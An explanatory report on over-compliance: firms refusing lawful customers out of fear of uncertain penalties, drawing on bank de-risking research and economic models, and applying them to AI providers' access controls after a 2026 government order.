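# Over-compliance by AI providers under unclear access rules

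## What is over-compliance?

Over-compliance happens when a firm refuses customers or uses that the law allows, to lower its own risk of breaking the law. Researchers have studied it since the 1980s, at first mostly among firms under environmental rules, according to *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (2024), a book chapter on over-compliance in banking. A factory that pollutes less than its permit allows benefits its neighbours, but a bank that goes further than the law requires usually does so by turning customers away. For more than a decade, critics have accused banks of turning away charities, money-transfer shops and small foreign banks on a large scale. The question of over-compliance arose in artificial intelligence in June 2026, when the US company Anthropic switched off two of its AI models for every customer after a government order about foreign nationals.

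Published definitions of over-compliance differ in scope. The broadest comes from Alena Douhan, the United Nations special rapporteur on unilateral sanctions. Douhan (2022), in *Secondary sanctions, civil and criminal penalties for circumvention of sanctions regimes*, describes it as "self-imposed restraints that go beyond the restrictions mandated by sanctions", whether the motive is fear of an accidental breach, fear for the firm's reputation, or a wish to save on compliance costs. Her later wording, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Balancing Sanctions and Human Rights* (2025), gives more weight to the fear of penalties. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering, also uses the term. In changes to those standards, FATF (2025) told national supervisors to look at the safeguards a bank already has, to avoid "overcompliance"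 that comes from an incomplete understanding of a risk.

The narrower sense, in which the firm refuses lawful business because it fears breaking the law, is more useful for studying the effects of unclear rules. A clearer rule can reduce that fear, but it can do little about a firm's worries about its reputation.

### Three things that look like it

Over-compliance is refusing service that the law allows in order to avoid the risk of breaking it. Suppose a dental clinic in Arvania, an invented country, uses an AI model to answer booking emails. US law bars service to companies that Arvania's army controls, but two dentists own the clinic, so serving it is legal. The provider has several hundred small customers in Arvania and no quick way to find out who owns them, and the fine for a single mistake is large. It therefore closes every account in the country, including the clinic's.

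If the law instead barred service to anyone in Arvania, the dentists would get the same email, but the provider would be obeying a strict rule. If the rule were a bad one, the fault would lie with whoever made it. Clearer wording would not help the dentists, because the rule would already be clear.

Or suppose that no law mentions Arvania, but the provider's security staff have traced a run of stolen credit cards to the country. The managers decide that the business is not worth the trouble and close the accounts there. The firm is being cautious for reasons unrelated to any rule, and it would keep the accounts closed even if every sanctions law were repealed.

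In the last case, the provider makes an ordinary business decision to drop its Arvanian clinics because it loses money on them. Each clinic pays $20 a month, while local payment fees and support in the local language cost the provider $30.

The clinic cannot tell from the email it receives which of these cases applies. Over-compliance is the only one in which serving the clinic would have been legal and the provider would have kept the clinic if it had been sure of that.

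The second question can be hard to answer, even for the provider. Suppose an ownership check costs $500 and the clinic brings in a profit of $100 a year. If the law clearly requires the check, refusing the clinic to avoid that cost is a commercial decision. If the law is unclear about how much checking is enough, the provider may have budgeted for a more thorough check than anyone would have asked for. In that case, fear of a breach is part of the reason for a decision that looks purely financial. Douhan's definition covers both cases because it counts saving on compliance costs as a motive. The narrower definition covers only the case where the duty is unclear, and only in part.

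### De-risking, and what the law asks of banks

A related practice in banking is called "de-risking". According to the Council of Europe's *De-risking*, FATF uses the term for cases where financial institutions end or restrict their dealings with clients, or with whole categories of clients, "to avoid, rather than manage, risk". A bank might manage the risk from a money-transfer shop by asking for its records, capping its transfers or watching its account more closely, whereas it would avoid the risk by closing the accounts of all such shops. FATF's standards call for banks to manage risk customer by customer, and require them to end a relationship only where they cannot reduce the risk of money laundering or terrorist financing.

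De-risking here means that a bank ends or limits service to a whole category of customers instead of managing each one's risk. American definitions differ on whether decisions about a single customer also count. Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 they do, and the Act covers failing to take customers on as well as dropping them. The U.S. Treasury (2023) reserves the word for indiscriminate decisions about broad categories. Just Security's *Treasury is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-risking* objects that the Treasury's definition leaves out the individual customer whom a bank drops after a superficial look. The objection is fair, but this report uses the narrower definition because the group decision is what distinguishes de-risking from an ordinary account closure.

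De-risking overlaps with over-compliance, but the term describes what a bank does, and the bank's reasons can vary. Those listed by the Council of Europe include low profits, worries about reputation and heightened regulatory expectations. Over-compliance is defined by why a firm refuses someone, even if it refuses only a single customer. A bank that leaves a whole sector because it is unprofitable is therefore de-risking, at least in common speech, but not over-complying.

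A bank's legal duties help explain its fear of a breach. Sanctions law, one of the two bodies of law that matter most here, bars banks from dealing with listed people, companies and countries. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the lists. According to the FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, a bank compares customers and payments with the lists, freezes any property in which a listed party has an interest, rejects other forbidden payments, and reports each freeze or rejection within ten business days. *OFAC vs FinCEN*, by the compliance-software company Sanction Scanner, explains that liability is strict, so a bank can break the law without meaning to. The maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according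 to the copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile carried in February 2026.

Money-laundering law requires banks to follow a process. A bank must establish who the customer is, find out who really owns or controls the account, judge how risky the customer is, and then monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Banks call the checks on identity and risk "know your customer", or KYC. The details are changing in the United States. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau in charge of these rules, proposed an overhaul of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes in April 2026. On November 17, FDIC (2026), the agency that insures US bank deposits, announced a further FinCEN proposal on customer checks.

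Both sets of duties are harder to meet when the customer is another bank. A correspondent bank makes cross-border payments for a second bank, the respondent, whose customers it has never met. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and "De-Risking" Issues* (2022) notes that the correspondent may still be liable for the respondent's breaches.

### How people reach an AI model, and what the provider learns about them

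An AI provider is a company that lets others use an AI model, or the computing power to run one, over the internet. Most people open an account through an app or a website. Software developers use a programming interface (API), which lets their own program send text to the provider's computers and receive the model's answer. A secret key identifies the account to bill. A developer who builds a homework helper this way may have 50,000 users, none of whom has ever dealt with the provider. Customers can also get access through a cloud reseller, a large computing company that offers other firms' models alongside its own services and handles the contract and the bill.

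What the provider learns about a user depends on how that person gets access. According to Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company collects a name, an email address and a phone number when someone opens an account directly, and it may collect payment details from those who buy something. It also receives what the person types and what the model answers. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, also lists device identifiers and a location derived from the user's IP address in its summary of the policy in force from January 2026.

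None of this establishes nationality. An internet address indicates a user's location, often wrongly if the user has a virtual private network, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere. Even a correct location doesn't show citizenship, since an engineer working in Ohio may be French. A bank card shows where somebody banks. People may mention their citizenship in a conversation with the model, but a provider could hardly base its customer checks on that.

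A provider could learn more from identity documents. Since July 8, 2026, Anthropic may ask consumers to confirm their age or identity in certain circumstances, and the evidence can include an image of a government-issued document, as VPN Central reported in *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. But most driving licences, unlike passports, do not show nationality, and the policy change does not cover business and developer accounts. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they need controls for evaluating users' nationality, which suggests that such controls were not yet routine.

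A provider knows even less about people who use its service through a business. It knows the company that signed the contract and may see the requests that the company's staff or customers send, but it is the company that knows who those people are. An archived version of Anthropic's policy treats a business customer as controlling its users' data and refers those users to the customer's own privacy policy. A correspondent bank has much the same problem with a respondent bank's customers.

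Companies that rent out raw computing power have also worked without bank-style checks. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, found that US cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before giving access to advanced AI computing. The companies could still see how much computing each customer used and shut a customer off at any time.

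### Where a provider can cut access

An access control is a legal or company rule about who may use a model or computing power, and for what. To apply one, a provider has to decide which users or uses to refuse, and the information it needs depends on that choice.

| Where the provider cuts | What happens | What the provider has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Person | One account closes | Which account belongs to that person |
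| Organisation | A company loses access, along with its staff and anyone who uses its products | Which accounts and keys belong to the company |
| Country | Sign-ups and connections from a territory fail | Where users are, or where they pay from |
| Owner | Companies under a given owner lose access, wherever they operate | Who controls each customer, sometimes through several layers of holding companies |
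| Type of request | The model stays available, but some questions get no answer | What the request is about |
| Whole model | Nobody can use it | Nothing about the users |

Providers usually block types of request with a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and stops those it classifies as dangerous. This is the only entry in the table where over-compliance can block a particular use without cutting off the customer. For example, a biology teacher could still have an account but be refused an answer to a lawful question about viruses.

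Ownership takes more work to establish than anything else on the list. An internet or billing address gives a rough indication of a user's country within a fraction of a second, and shutting down a whole model requires no knowledge of the users at all. When a rule depends on ownership, which the provider cannot see, the provider is tempted to cut off access by country instead, as in the invented Arvanian case. Nationality is not in the table because providers seldom record it, so a provider that has to exclude foreign nationals at short notice must find a substitute. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access at the level of the whole model "to ensure compliance" (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

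### Bright-line rules and open standards

Lawmakers can draw a boundary in two broad ways. One is a bright-line rule, which anyone can check without judgement because it uses something like a number or a list. For example, US banks must report every cash transaction over $10,000. The FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter of its examination manual, explains that several transactions in one business day count as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person. A cashier can apply most of this rule by adding up the amounts and comparing the total with $10,000.

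An open standard describes the quality of conduct the law requires and leaves somebody to decide, case by case, whether the firm has met it. FinCEN's April proposal, summarised in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), would require a bank's controls to be "reasonably designed" to identify its risks and its programme to be "risk-based", with more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. There is no numerical threshold for when a bank has done enough. Definitions do not always make such terms clearer. FATF defines a "proportionate" measure as one that "appropriately corresponds" to the risk and "effectively mitigates" it, but "appropriately" is as open to dispute as "proportionate".

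There are good reasons to use standards instead of fixed rules. A launderer can stay under a $10,000 threshold by spreading smaller deposits over several days, and a fixed list of checks treats a pensioner's savings account the same as an arms dealer's. Until 2012, FATF's standards required countries to prescribe the checks that banks had to make, though from 2003 they allowed some adjustment for risk. Since then, as *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* recounts, they have required countries and banks to assess their risks and do more where the risk is higher. At first, countries could choose whether to let banks do less where the risk is lower, but since February 2025 FATF has required countries to allow and encourage it. With this freedom, a bank has to make its own judgement, and an examiner may later disagree with it. FinCEN's proposal is meant to limit this problem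 by stopping examiners and auditors from substituting their own subjective judgement for a bank's reasonable programme.

A rule is unclear if a careful firm cannot work out in advance where the boundary lies, what checks it must make, or what penalty it faces. Even a bright-line rule can be unclear in this sense. "No service to foreign nationals" has a fairly sharp boundary, since citizenship is a legal status, but a provider may still not know whether it can rely on a customer's own statement, whether it needs a passport, or what happens if the passport is forged. Sanctions lists have a milder form of the problem. The list is exact, but a bank that finds a customer with the same name as a listed person still has to decide whether the two are the same person.

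A standard can become fairly predictable if the regulator publishes worked examples or offers a safe harbour, which is a promise of no liability for anyone who meets stated conditions. For example, "Take reasonable steps to keep the model from hostile governments" is vague on its own. If the regulator adds that a provider has taken reasonable steps when it checks a business customer's registration and screens the customer's owners against a named list, the dentists in Arvania have a good chance of keeping their account.

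## Why would a firm block more than the law requires?

A firm that is unsure where the legal limit lies can protect itself by staying well within it. The standard economic account comes from Craswell and Calfee's *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984), *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), which sets out a formal model, and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They found that uncertainty gives a firm a reason to do less, because it may get away with doing too little, but also a reason to do more, because each extra precaution lowers the chance of having to pay anything at all. Which incentive is stronger depends mainly on how uncertain the law is and how large a penalty the firm faces for falling just short.

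### How strict to be

Suppose a provider is deciding how strictly to screen its customers. Each point of strictness costs it $50,000 in staff time and lost sales. A regulator will later decide how strict the provider should have been, and the provider must pay $10 million if it fell short by even one point. The provider is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average cost.

If the provider knows the law requires 40 points, it spends $2 million to reach 40 and stops there, because a 41st point would gain it nothing.

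Now suppose the provider is unsure where the line falls. Its best guess is still 40, but the possible values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the line is between 30 and 50. Stopping at 40 would leave a 50% chance of the $10 million penalty. Adding one more point costs $50,000 and lowers that chance by about four percentage points, which saves $400,000 on average. The provider keeps adding points until the next one would lower the chance by only half a percentage point, saving an average of $50,000, the same as it costs. That happens at about 60, which is 50% stricter than its best guess.

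With a standard deviation of 100, the provider has almost no idea what the law requires. The curve is so flat that an extra point never lowers the chance of a penalty by more than 0.4 percentage points. Each point would cost the provider $50,000 and reduce its expected penalty by less than $40,000, so it does nothing.

| Standard deviation of the line | Strictness the provider chooses | Chance of falling short | Average total cost |
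|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (line known) | 40 | 0% | $2.0m |
| 10 | 60 | 2% | $3.2m |
| 20 | 73 | 5% | $4.1m |
| 50 | 88 | 17% | $6.1m |
| 100 | 0 | 66% | $6.6m |

The overshoot is greatest at a standard deviation of around 50, and the provider gives up at a little under 80. The chance of a breach rises with each row of the table, even while the provider is getting stricter. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, found the same pattern more generally. He reran Craswell and Calfee's simulations alongside his own and concluded that clearer law usually leads to more compliance, meaning a higher probability that the authorities will accept what the firm did. The result held for several curves besides the normal one, though he notes that simulations are not a proof. A regulator that leaves a rule vague to encourage extra caution may therefore get more breaches as well as more caution.

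The provider's choice also depends on the size of the penalty. With a standard deviation of 10, cutting the penalty from $10 million to $3 million would bring the provider down from 60 points to about 53. At $2 million it would stop screening, and no flat penalty would make it choose 40 points.

### The general model

Calfee and Craswell measure risky conduct instead of strictness, so a higher value on their scale means less caution. Their example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Let x be the amount of risk the railway takes, B(x) its benefit from taking that risk, and L(x) the expected harm to the farmers. F(x) is the probability that a court will set the legal limit below x, which would make the railway liable for all the harm. The railway's expected gain is therefore B(x) − F(x)L(x).

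The socially best level of risk, x*, is the one at which a little more risk would bring the railway as much benefit as it does the farmers harm. Whether the railway wants to stay there depends on how its expected gain changes at that point:

[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

The primes stand for rates of change. If the result is positive, the railway does better by taking more risk than is best for society, and if it is negative, by taking less. The term [1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) favours more risk, because the railway can ignore the extra harm to the extent that it may escape liability. The term F′(x*) L(x*) favours caution, because slightly less risk means a slightly lower chance of paying for the whole of the harm. The second term outweighs the first when the liability is large and a small change in conduct makes a real difference to the chance of incurring it. In the screening example the liability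 is $10 million, and the provider reaches the flat part of the curve only at about 60.

Calfee and Craswell show that courts' mistakes can change a firm's behaviour even when they are as likely to be too lenient as too harsh. Earlier writers, including the legal scholar Richard Posner, had suggested that only biased errors would do so. In Calfee and Craswell's example with perfectly balanced errors, the firm takes too much care unless the best level of risk is close to zero. They also correct the traditional advice to double the fine if offenders escape half the time. Where the standard is uncertain and a liable firm pays for all the harm, the right multiplier is always smaller than this advice implies, and sometimes below one.

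"Over-compliance" in these papers means taking more care than is best for society, which is not quite the same as refusing service that the law allows. Raskolnikov objects that nobody knows the socially best level of care for most real rules. He therefore measures conduct against the law, which is also the more useful standard for access rules.

### Does a narrow miss cost as much as a wide one?

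Firms have a reason to be overly cautious only because the penalty jumps as soon as they fall short of the legal standard. If the penalty started at zero and grew with the size of the shortfall, a firm that narrowly missed the standard would pay almost nothing. Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty would then only lead firms to take too little care.

According to Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady think negligence law should be understood as making a careless party pay only for injuries that proper care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, a cricket ground has a ten-foot fence, and a court decides it should have been eleven feet. The owner should pay for injuries from balls that flew between ten and eleven feet high, but not from balls that would have cleared either fence. With liability limited in this way, the owner has no reason to build a fence higher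 than makes sense, even if he expects the court to get the height wrong. Schwartz finds the argument persuasive in principle, but he points out that it is often hard to tell which injuries more care would have prevented, as with a speeding car, and that courts then often make the careless party pay for all of them.

Over-compliance is more likely under legal regimes where penalties jump sharply once a firm breaks the rules. Under US sanctions law, for example, even a small forbidden payment made by mistake can bring a large fine. The jump would be much smaller if a regulator set its fines according to how far a firm fell short.

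### Whether to serve a group at all

A provider can also avoid deciding how strict to be by refusing a whole group of customers. In that choice, the cost of finding out what the law requires matters as much as the penalty for breaking it.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law gets its content before or after people act. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) adds that when guidance is easy to get in advance, fewer people give up lawful activities for fear of a penalty, and fewer break the law by mistake.

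When legal guidance is expensive, Kaplow expects people with a lot to gain from an activity to go ahead without it, and those with a moderate amount to gain to pay for it. People with little to gain may give up the activity, even if it is legal.

A provider has little to gain from small accounts, for example. It might have 10,000 customers in one country, each worth $200 a year in profit before the cost of any checks. The law forbids it to serve about ten of them, or one in a thousand. Checking customers costs $500,000 to set up and run, plus $30 per customer, and catches 90% of the prohibited ones. About one gets through, which the provider at first expects to cost it $100,000.

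On those terms the provider keeps the group and earns about $1.1 million. It would earn about $1.0 million if it skipped the checks and paid for all ten. Then its lawyers warn that a missed case has a 10% chance of costing $15 million instead. That raises the average cost of a missed case to $1.59 million, and the provider now loses money on the group.

| | 10,000 customers, $100,000 per missed case | 10,000 customers, 10% chance of $15m | 100,000 customers, 10% chance of $15m |
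|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before checks | $2.0m | $2.0m | $20.0m |
| Cost of checks | $0.8m | $0.8m | $3.5m |
| Expected penalties | $0.1m | $1.6m | $15.9m |
| Result | $1.1m profit | $0.4m loss | $0.6m profit |

The provider closes all 10,000 accounts, although about 9,990 of them are lawful. It keeps serving a country with 100,000 customers, where the rule, the share of prohibited customers and the penalty are the same.

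The difference between the two countries comes from the fixed cost of checking. After paying for the individual check and the expected penalty, the provider has $11 left from each customer, so it needs about 45,000 customers to cover the $500,000 fixed cost. It will therefore stop serving smaller groups first, however law-abiding they are. An unclear rule can also raise the fixed cost, since the provider may need outside lawyers and a more elaborate system to be confident that its checks are good enough. If the fixed cost rose above $1.6 million, the provider would stop serving the group of 10,000 even at the original $100,000 penalty.

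Lawyers can also make firms less cautious. Raskolnikov argues that advisers tend to settle on a shared reading of a vague rule, and that clients then press them to approve cheaper and cheaper ways of meeting it, so compliance declines over time unless the regulator steps in. Many of his examples come from tax, where a single legal opinion can determine whether a merger worth billions goes ahead. Firms don't commission such opinions for a $200 account, so this pressure is unlikely to help small customers much.

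### Is it the doubt or the size of the penalty?

In the example of the 10,000 customers, the provider leaves because the average penalty has risen. If a missed case cost either nothing or $200,000, with equal probability, the provider would still expect to pay $100,000 and earn $1.1 million. It would leave even if the regulator published a fixed penalty of $1.59 million. Clarifying the penalty preserves the group's access only if the true figure is lower than the provider feared. For 10,000 customers, it would have to be below about $1.2 million per missed case.

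Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, reach the same conclusion for risk-neutral firms when the size of a penalty varies for reasons unrelated to the law. But uncertainty about what the law requires does make firms worse off if the authorities pursue serious breaches more often than slight ones, or punish them more heavily. A summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) explains why. A firm that turns out to be well within the law does no better than one that only just complied, but a firm far outside it does much worse than one that narrowly missed. A vaguer rule makes both extremes more likely, and only the bad one affects what the firm pays. An unclear rule therefore often raises the average penalty as well as making it less predictable, and it can be difficult to separate these two causes of over-compliance.

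Economists usually treat large companies as indifferent to risk, because shareholders can spread their money over many firms, but a small company may not survive one big fine. The group of 100,000 customers earns the provider $0.6 million on average, but results vary widely. If ten prohibited customers get through, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least two of them will each lead to a $15 million penalty, leaving the provider with a loss of more than $14 million. A firm without that much in reserve might sensibly leave a profitable market. Calfee and Craswell show in an appendix that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to be cautious whenever a liable firm has to pay for all the harm.

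### Who gets blamed for a wrong refusal?

Firms usually face penalties for serving a prohibited customer, but seldom for refusing a permitted one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) modelled the effects of a similar imbalance in the penalties US banks face over reporting suspicious transactions. The authorities deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not plan around it. They fined a bank for failing to report a payment that they later prosecuted as laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one.

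In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the payment is criminal. It then decides whether to file a report. The bank reports even an innocent-looking payment once the expected fine for not reporting exceeds the cost of filing. If a report costs $100 to file, and the chance that such a payment will lead to a prosecution is one in 100,000, any fine above $10 million will make the bank report it.

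In Takáts's model, banks don't monitor payments if fines are too low. At a moderate level, they monitor and report only the suspicious payments. If fines are very high, they report everything. Investigators then learn nothing from a report and catch no more launderers than if banks reported nothing, although the banks have paid for all the monitoring and filing. The model also implies, counterintuitively, that fines should be lower when the laundering is more harmful, because authorities investigate serious crimes more, which already makes a missed report riskier for the bank.

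The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts points out that the yearly number of reports from US banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while prosecutions peaked in 1999. That fits the model, but law enforcement changed in so many other ways after the attacks of September 2001 that the comparison cannot establish the cause. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) had better data in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*. They compared Italian banks' reports before and after official inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks can evidently improve their work as well as produce too many reports,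 and the model itself implies such an improvement when fines start out too low.

Refusing a customer loses the firm some business, unlike filing an unnecessary report, but the employee who decides may not notice the loss. In the country with 100,000 customers, the provider has already paid for the check by the time an applicant passes it. The average applicant is then worth about $41 to the provider, which is the $200 profit less an expected penalty of $159, so the provider should accept. The compliance analyst who handles the file gets none of the $41. If the applicant turns out to be prohibited, the analyst's name is on the approval, whereas a wrongly refused applicant will probably go elsewhere and never come up again. The analyst therefore has good reason to refuse, even though the firm's owners would prefer to accept. The more the rules leave to the analyst's judgement, the more fear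 of blame can affect the decision.

The firm's owners have little reason to count what refused customers lose. Suppose each lawful customer in the group of 10,000 values the service at $300 a year more than its price. Closing the accounts saves the provider about $0.4 million but costs those customers about $3 million. The penalty only moves money from one party to another, so the benefit to society of closing the accounts is preventing the harm that the one missed customer would do. Closing them is worthwhile for society only if that harm exceeds about $4.2 million, which is the customers' loss plus the $1.2 million that the provider would have earned before penalties. The harm might be far greater than that if the customer would use the service to help build a weapon, but it would be far less for most stolen-card fraud.

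## What did banks do, and did unclear rules cause it?

Since at least 2011, banks have cut ties with many foreign banks, money-transfer firms and charities. Few people dispute this, but the cause is contested. The same period brought record fines, stricter capital rules and very low interest rates, any of which could have made small customers not worth keeping.

### How far did banks withdraw?

The best figures on correspondent banking come from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, publishes yearly statistics based on them. Nance, Tsingou and Kay (2021) used these statistics in *Heat versus Light* to trace banks' withdrawal from 2011 to 2019. The number of active correspondents fell by 22%, and the number of country pairs with direct payment traffic by about 12%.

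The number of correspondents fell in every region, by between 13.6% in Northern America and 34.2% in the rest of the Americas. Banks on small islands also lost direct contact with many countries. The average number of countries that banks dealt with directly fell by 40.5% in Melanesia, 35.8% in Polynesia and 33.4% in the Caribbean, but by only 6.8% in Africa.

Payments kept growing all the same. The number of messages rose by about 45% and their total value by about 22%, so fewer links were carrying more money. But the value fell in 78 of the 228 jurisdictions, and places that lost links fared very differently:

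| 2011–2019 | Links to banks abroad | Number of payments | Value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanuatu | −57.8% | +44.8% | +65.4% |
| Hong Kong | −16.8% | +43.5% | +142.3% |
| Bahamas | −34.7% | +39.8% | −32.7% |
| Latvia | −38.8% | −58.8% | −77.7% |

The number of links is therefore a poor guide to whether people in a country can still send and receive money.

The most detailed survey of US banks is *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO asked 406 banks, including all 115 that operated near the Mexican border, about accounts they had closed or refused between 2014 and 2016. The weighted response rate was 46.5%. An estimated 80% of the border banks, give or take 11 percentage points, had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk.

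Most of those closures were probably not de-risking. Among border banks that had closed accounts, 93% said they had done so after filing reports of suspicious activity, and 80% said customers had not answered their questions adequately. A bank that closes an account for such reasons is mostly doing what the law expects. GAO's definition of de-risking also excludes closures based on credible evidence of suspicious activity.

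GAO also asked why banks refused or limited accounts for kinds of business that it classed as high-risk, which is closer to over-compliance. About 75% of border banks did this to money services businesses, which include money-transfer firms. An estimated 80% of border banks (coincidentally the same figure and margin of error as before) cited regulators' closer attention to such customers as a reason. One bank told GAO that it had stopped serving money services businesses because it wanted to look good to its regulator. Another stayed out of a border town where it expected plenty of business, because the penalty for a compliance failure there might close the whole bank.

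Some bankers also admitted to filing reports on activity they did not find suspicious, to avoid criticism from examiners. Takáts modelled this behaviour, which can lead a bank to close the customer's account. Three of the 19 border banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, from one to four. Some of the closures that banks attributed to suspicious activity may therefore have started with a report that the bank filed to protect itself.

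GAO also found that, nationwide, counties with a higher risk of money laundering were more likely to lose bank branches, but so were counties that were more urban, younger or richer. In the border region, 18 of the 32 counties with a bank lost no branches between 2013 and 2016, while five lost at least a tenth of theirs.

Charities more often complain of slow and expensive service than of closed accounts. Nance and colleagues report a 2016 survey of US non-profits for the Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group. About two-thirds of those with international banking needs had met obstacles, though only 15% met them regularly. Almost 37% had transfers delayed, and 33% were charged higher fees. Small organisations had more trouble than large ones.

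Money-transfer firms depend on banks to move their customers' money, so a closed account can put one out of business. In GAO's survey, 58% of border banks had closed accounts of money services businesses. The best-known British case is Dahabshiil, which sends money from Somalis abroad to their relatives. *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* reports that Barclays was the last large British bank to serve the firm, and that its decision to close the account threatened the flow of money from Britain to Somalia.

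### The HSBC and BNP Paribas fines

In December 2012, HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion, a record at the time, for letting Mexican drug money pass through the bank and for breaking US sanctions. In June 2014, BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for breaking US sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. It had set aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs.

*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) treats the BNP fine as a shock to the whole industry. The fine was more than four times the previous record, and the US Justice Department made clear that it could prosecute any transaction in the world that threatened the integrity of the US financial system. For example, a Frankfurt bank that handled dollar payments for a Sarajevo bank now had to consider how US prosecutors might view the Sarajevo bank's customers.

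BNP set aside $1.1 billion for its penalty and eventually paid $8.9 billion, even though it knew far more about its own conduct than any outsider did. That gap is some of the best evidence that banks could not predict their penalties. The provision may have understated what BNP expected to pay, since a bank in negotiations has reasons not to reveal that figure. Even so, other banks could reasonably conclude that their own estimates might also be far too low. The fine therefore both raised the penalty that banks expected and made them less certain of it.

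Nance and colleagues doubt that careful banks had much to fear. According to a US Senate investigation, HSBC had understaffed its compliance department, failed to review transactions its own systems had flagged, and classed its foreign affiliates as low-risk although the law required the opposite. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) likewise describes the violations behind the largest US penalties as repeated, systematic and egregious.

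They also argue that HSBC could easily afford the fine, which came to 0.07% of its assets, but profit is a better measure because a bank's assets are mostly loans and investments funded with other people's money. HSBC made $15.33 billion in 2012, so the fine took about an eighth of a year's profit. When a bank decides whether to keep one small respondent, it compares the possible penalty with what it earns from that respondent, which is a tiny fraction of its total profit.

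They also object that many of the largest fines were more for breaking sanctions than for money laundering. By the IMF's count, fines related to money laundering and terrorist financing made up only 16% of what banks had paid for misconduct. This weakens the case against money-laundering rules in particular. It weakens the case that banks over-complied less, because a bank may also refuse lawful customers out of fear of sanctions law.

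The dates are a stronger objection to blaming the fines. The number of correspondents was already falling in 2011, before either penalty, and the IMF traces the decline to the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators made banks hold more capital and banks began to concentrate on their main markets. Borchert and colleagues instead see a break in 2014, but they measure how concentrated the business is between each pair of countries, which was stable until then and rose steadily afterwards. Both accounts can be right, because concentration can stay the same while large and small banks withdraw at similar rates. The fines most likely sped up a retreat that had begun for other reasons.

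Nance's email interview with Thomas Curry, one of the main US bank regulators at the time, provides some support for this. Curry wrote that the prospect of criminal prosecution had been "a major motivation for banks."

### What happened to exporters?

A company in a small country usually needs a correspondent bank to get paid by a customer abroad. Borchert and colleagues measured what happened to such companies in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. They asked 23 local banks about the correspondents they had lost, and mapped the banks' branches. They counted a town as affected once a bank with a branch there had lost a correspondent.

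They then matched each exporter in an affected town with one in a town that had not yet lost a correspondent. The two firms came from the same country and industry, and had similar exports, assets and productivity. The final sample had 23,751 firms in 706 towns. They compared how the two groups changed over time, so lasting differences between towns would not distort the result. They had to assume that both groups would otherwise have developed in the same way.

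| Compared with similar firms elsewhere | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exporting at all | 3.8 percentage points lower | 35.2 points lower after four years |
| Export revenue | No clear difference | 53.2% lower after two years |
| Number of employees | 3.3% lower within a year | 11.8% lower after four years |

Some firms sold more at home, but not enough to make up for the lost exports. Evidently, many firms could not just switch to another local bank.

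The comparison looks fairly sound. Under the main statistical method, the two groups of exporters followed similar trends before the banks lost their correspondents, although a second method showed small differences. Local conditions such as the number of firms, the size of local banks and night-time brightness (a rough measure of wealth) did not predict which towns would be affected.

The largest figure in the table, a 35.2-point fall in the chance of exporting after four years, is less secure. It comes from linking each firm to every bank branch in its town. When Borchert and colleagues instead linked each firm to its own main bank, the initial fall was 5.1 points. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), a reprinted column by Borchert and De Haas, gives later estimates based on main banks. The chance of exporting fell by 5.2 points at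 first and by 19.8 points after four years, when export revenue was 57% lower. The four-year fall is still large, but it is not much more than half the town-based figure. *Broken Relationships*, the journal version by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues due to appear in the *Review of Financial Studies*, adds that some firms closed and that small and medium-sized firms suffered most.

The researchers also examined trade in 17 countries of emerging Europe in the year before and the year after the BNP fine. They compared countries that had lost many correspondents (19% on average) with countries that had lost few (7%). Export growth fell by 8 percentage points more in the first group, and import growth by 24 points more. Average export growth before the fine had been 15%. This comparison is less reliable than the one between towns, because something else may have affected trade in the harder-hit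 countries that year. The results were similar when the researchers excluded trade with Russia and Ukraine, which were then in conflict.

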